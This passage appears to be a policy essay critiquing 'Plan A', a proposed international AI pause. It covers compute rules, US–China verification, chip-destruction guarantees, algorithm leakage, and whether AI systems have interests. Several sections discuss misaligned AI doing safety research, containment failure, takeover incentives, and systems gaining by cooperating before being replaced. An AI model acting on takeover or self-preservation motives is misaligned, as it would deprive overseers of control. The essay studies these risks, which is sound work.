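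- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers (perhaps 70%) and for safety work (perhaps 25%);
- a limit on which AI may do AI research, for instance only models that finished training at least nine months earlier;
- a maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would enforce.

The nine-month rule directly slows the feedback loop. If six generations of AI separate early transformative AI from superintelligence, and each must help build the next, the interval is at least four and a half years. A company could weaken the rule's effect by using the same old model to build several generations, though progress would then be slower anyway.

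In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September, Kokotajlo recommended cutting the share of computing power that leading companies spend on AI research from about half to something like 10%. If labour and chips contribute equally to progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, a fivefold cut in both would make progress about five times slower, so a six-month interval would last two and a half years. Kokotajlo also guessed at a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, so a law passed in 2027 would leave little time to spare.

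Four months before Amodei's essay, Anthropic's own *2028* (2026) made the usual case against slowing down. It argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, because AI will soon make it possible to repress citizens on a new scale and change the balance of power. The two positions can be reconciled if the delay is shorter than America's lead. Tighter limits on chip sales to China would then allow more time for safety work as well as help the United States compete. But a company or country that regards its lead as protection won't willingly give up all of it.

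Others object that stopping would delay the benefits of superintelligence. Semafor reports criticism from people who want faster progress and reject the view that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo answered that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". Rodriguez and Cox note that even AI frozen at its 2026 level would transform society about as much as the internet did, over some 20 years. In Plan A, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032. According to Hamamoto, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubts that any realistic scenario has such growth. If he is right, people would give up more by waiting than the scenario suggests, because they would get less from expert-level AI in the meantime. But slower growth from expert-level AI might also mean that superintelligence is further away.

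### Whether rivals would agree and comply

Plan A relies on inspection instead of trust. Alexander expects the equipment for monitoring data centres to take one or two years to develop. But even perfect inspection can only verify compliance with terms that both sides have already agreed on, and Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that reaching agreement is the harder part. Plan A gives Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, which would make the deal attractive to Beijing and unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's advantage as containment.

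A similar problem exists inside China. A commenter on the announcement notes that the scenario explains why an agreement would benefit China, but not why it would benefit the few leaders who decide, who might have less power over richer citizens. Another commenter replies that without an agreement those leaders would lose the race, and perhaps everything else too. That argument works only if the leaders believe superintelligence is near.

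US–China talks so far give modest grounds for hope at best. At the first official dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, the US sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted to discuss export controls (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). According to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Axios reported in September that the governments had also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. None of these steps limits AI development. In August 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) gave a 17% chance of a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030, and 36% by 2040.

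*The scramble* notes that treaties usually take many years to take effect because hundreds of experts have to settle definitions and procedures. If leaders begin negotiating only when AI companies are months from superintelligence, they will need domestic rules that a government can impose until a treaty takes effect.

### A sudden jump when the pause ends

If the agreement collapsed, the chips built during the pause would make a renewed race faster. Under Plan A, the world has about 200 times as many chips in 2034 as at the start. A country that kept its share would gain, from the extra chips alone, more than two years' worth of AI progress at the recent pace.

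The AI Futures Project proposes placing new data centres where their owners can't defend them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If the deal between the two countries collapsed, each would destroy its own chips to stop the other from seizing them, and both would use a smaller stock they had agreed to keep in storage. The race would then resume from roughly where it stopped.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives reasons to doubt that the threat to destroy the chips would work. Destroying them would immediately hurt the citizens and companies that relied on them. It also wouldn't help China win, because an American project that was already ahead could copy its models to safety first. Each government would therefore carry out the threat only if it were still convinced that a fast takeoff was intolerably dangerous, and a new president might not be. This is a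 serious weakness, because the arrangement is least reliable when one side has stopped worrying about misalignment, which is the situation it exists for.

A simpler remedy is to build fewer chips. One commenter prefers a version of Plan A that restricts the supply of chips and lets algorithms improve, and thinks this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. It would leave less hardware for a sudden jump, but also less for running AIs that do research, and a secret project could use the better algorithms. A sudden jump is much less of a danger if the pause ends on purpose, since regulators can raise the ceiling one step at a time.

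### AI researchers that nobody can trust

The systems that do the safety research during the pause may be misaligned. One commenter doubts that humans would still have a choice about handing over power after living with millions of human-level AI systems for ten years. The AI Futures Project replies that the answer depends on whether careful developers can contain AI up to about the level of top experts, and whether people can then solve alignment within a few years. The pause has to happen at a lower level of ability if developers can't contain AI that capable, and it has to last longer if alignment takes more than a few years.

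The reply is reasonable, but it requires someone to notice in time that the first claim is false. It also treats containment as keeping systems inside data centres. In the scenario, AI and robots do about 85% of the work by 2035, measured by economic value. Even if no system escapes, people could lose the ability to refuse what AI systems recommend, as in the accounts of gradual disempowerment. A pause at a lower level would reduce both dangers but would also slow research.

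### Algorithms that escape the rules

Governments can count chips, but they can't easily track new algorithms, so the agreement might fail if someone discovered one efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware. One commenter thinks researchers probably will, and would ban them from publishing or even sharing advances. Another replies that a ban that placed Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories would give both governments the same secret advances, and each could then run superintelligence without the other knowing.

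Plan A instead makes companies publish, which removes much of the profit from discovering better algorithms. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* suggests that people could also learn which methods are dangerous and stop using them. However, a secret project can read the same papers. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates how much of all AI progress such a project could use, and how much of the information relevant to safety decisions would reach the wider world.

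| Rule | Progress a secret project could use | Safety information that reaches the world |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish all training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors pass on agreed safety information | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors pass on almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

Companies could also hide discoveries from the regulator. One commenter imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about making its AI more pleasant to use. The model is also slightly smarter, but no benchmark shows it. The American regulator is busy with other complaints, and by the time it acts, rivals in several countries have copied the method. The commenter doubts that this kind of regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. That guess seems more realistic than the scenario's assumption that competent officials settle such cases quickly. If algorithms keep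 improving at half their usual pace, a five-year pause still allows two and a half years' worth of software progress.

### The interests of the AI systems

If expert-level AI systems have interests of their own, a pause could wrong them. Billions of systems might spend five years working under guard while people decided whether to trust, change or replace them. Nobody knows whether such systems would have experiences that matter morally, and Plan A doesn't depend on the answer. But it offers rewards to misaligned systems that cooperate, partly because a system that can gain by cooperating has less reason to attempt a takeover before people replace it.

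A commenter objects that this rewards misaligned AI but not aligned AI. Another replies that an aligned system would want what people want, so people would reward it by pursuing their own aims. This reply overlooks that a system might share most human aims and still want something for itself. The AI Futures Project accepts that aligned systems should be rewarded too, since many systems will fall somewhere between aligned and misaligned, and says that how to do this needs more research.

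The same commenter worries that developers will see any wish for better treatment as a sign of misalignment, train it away, and later take the system's silence as proof that it wanted nothing. Researchers could guard against this by asking systems about their preferences before and after that training, and by keeping the earlier versions. A pause would give them years to do so, but it would also multiply the number of systems affected if they were wrong about what the systems wanted.
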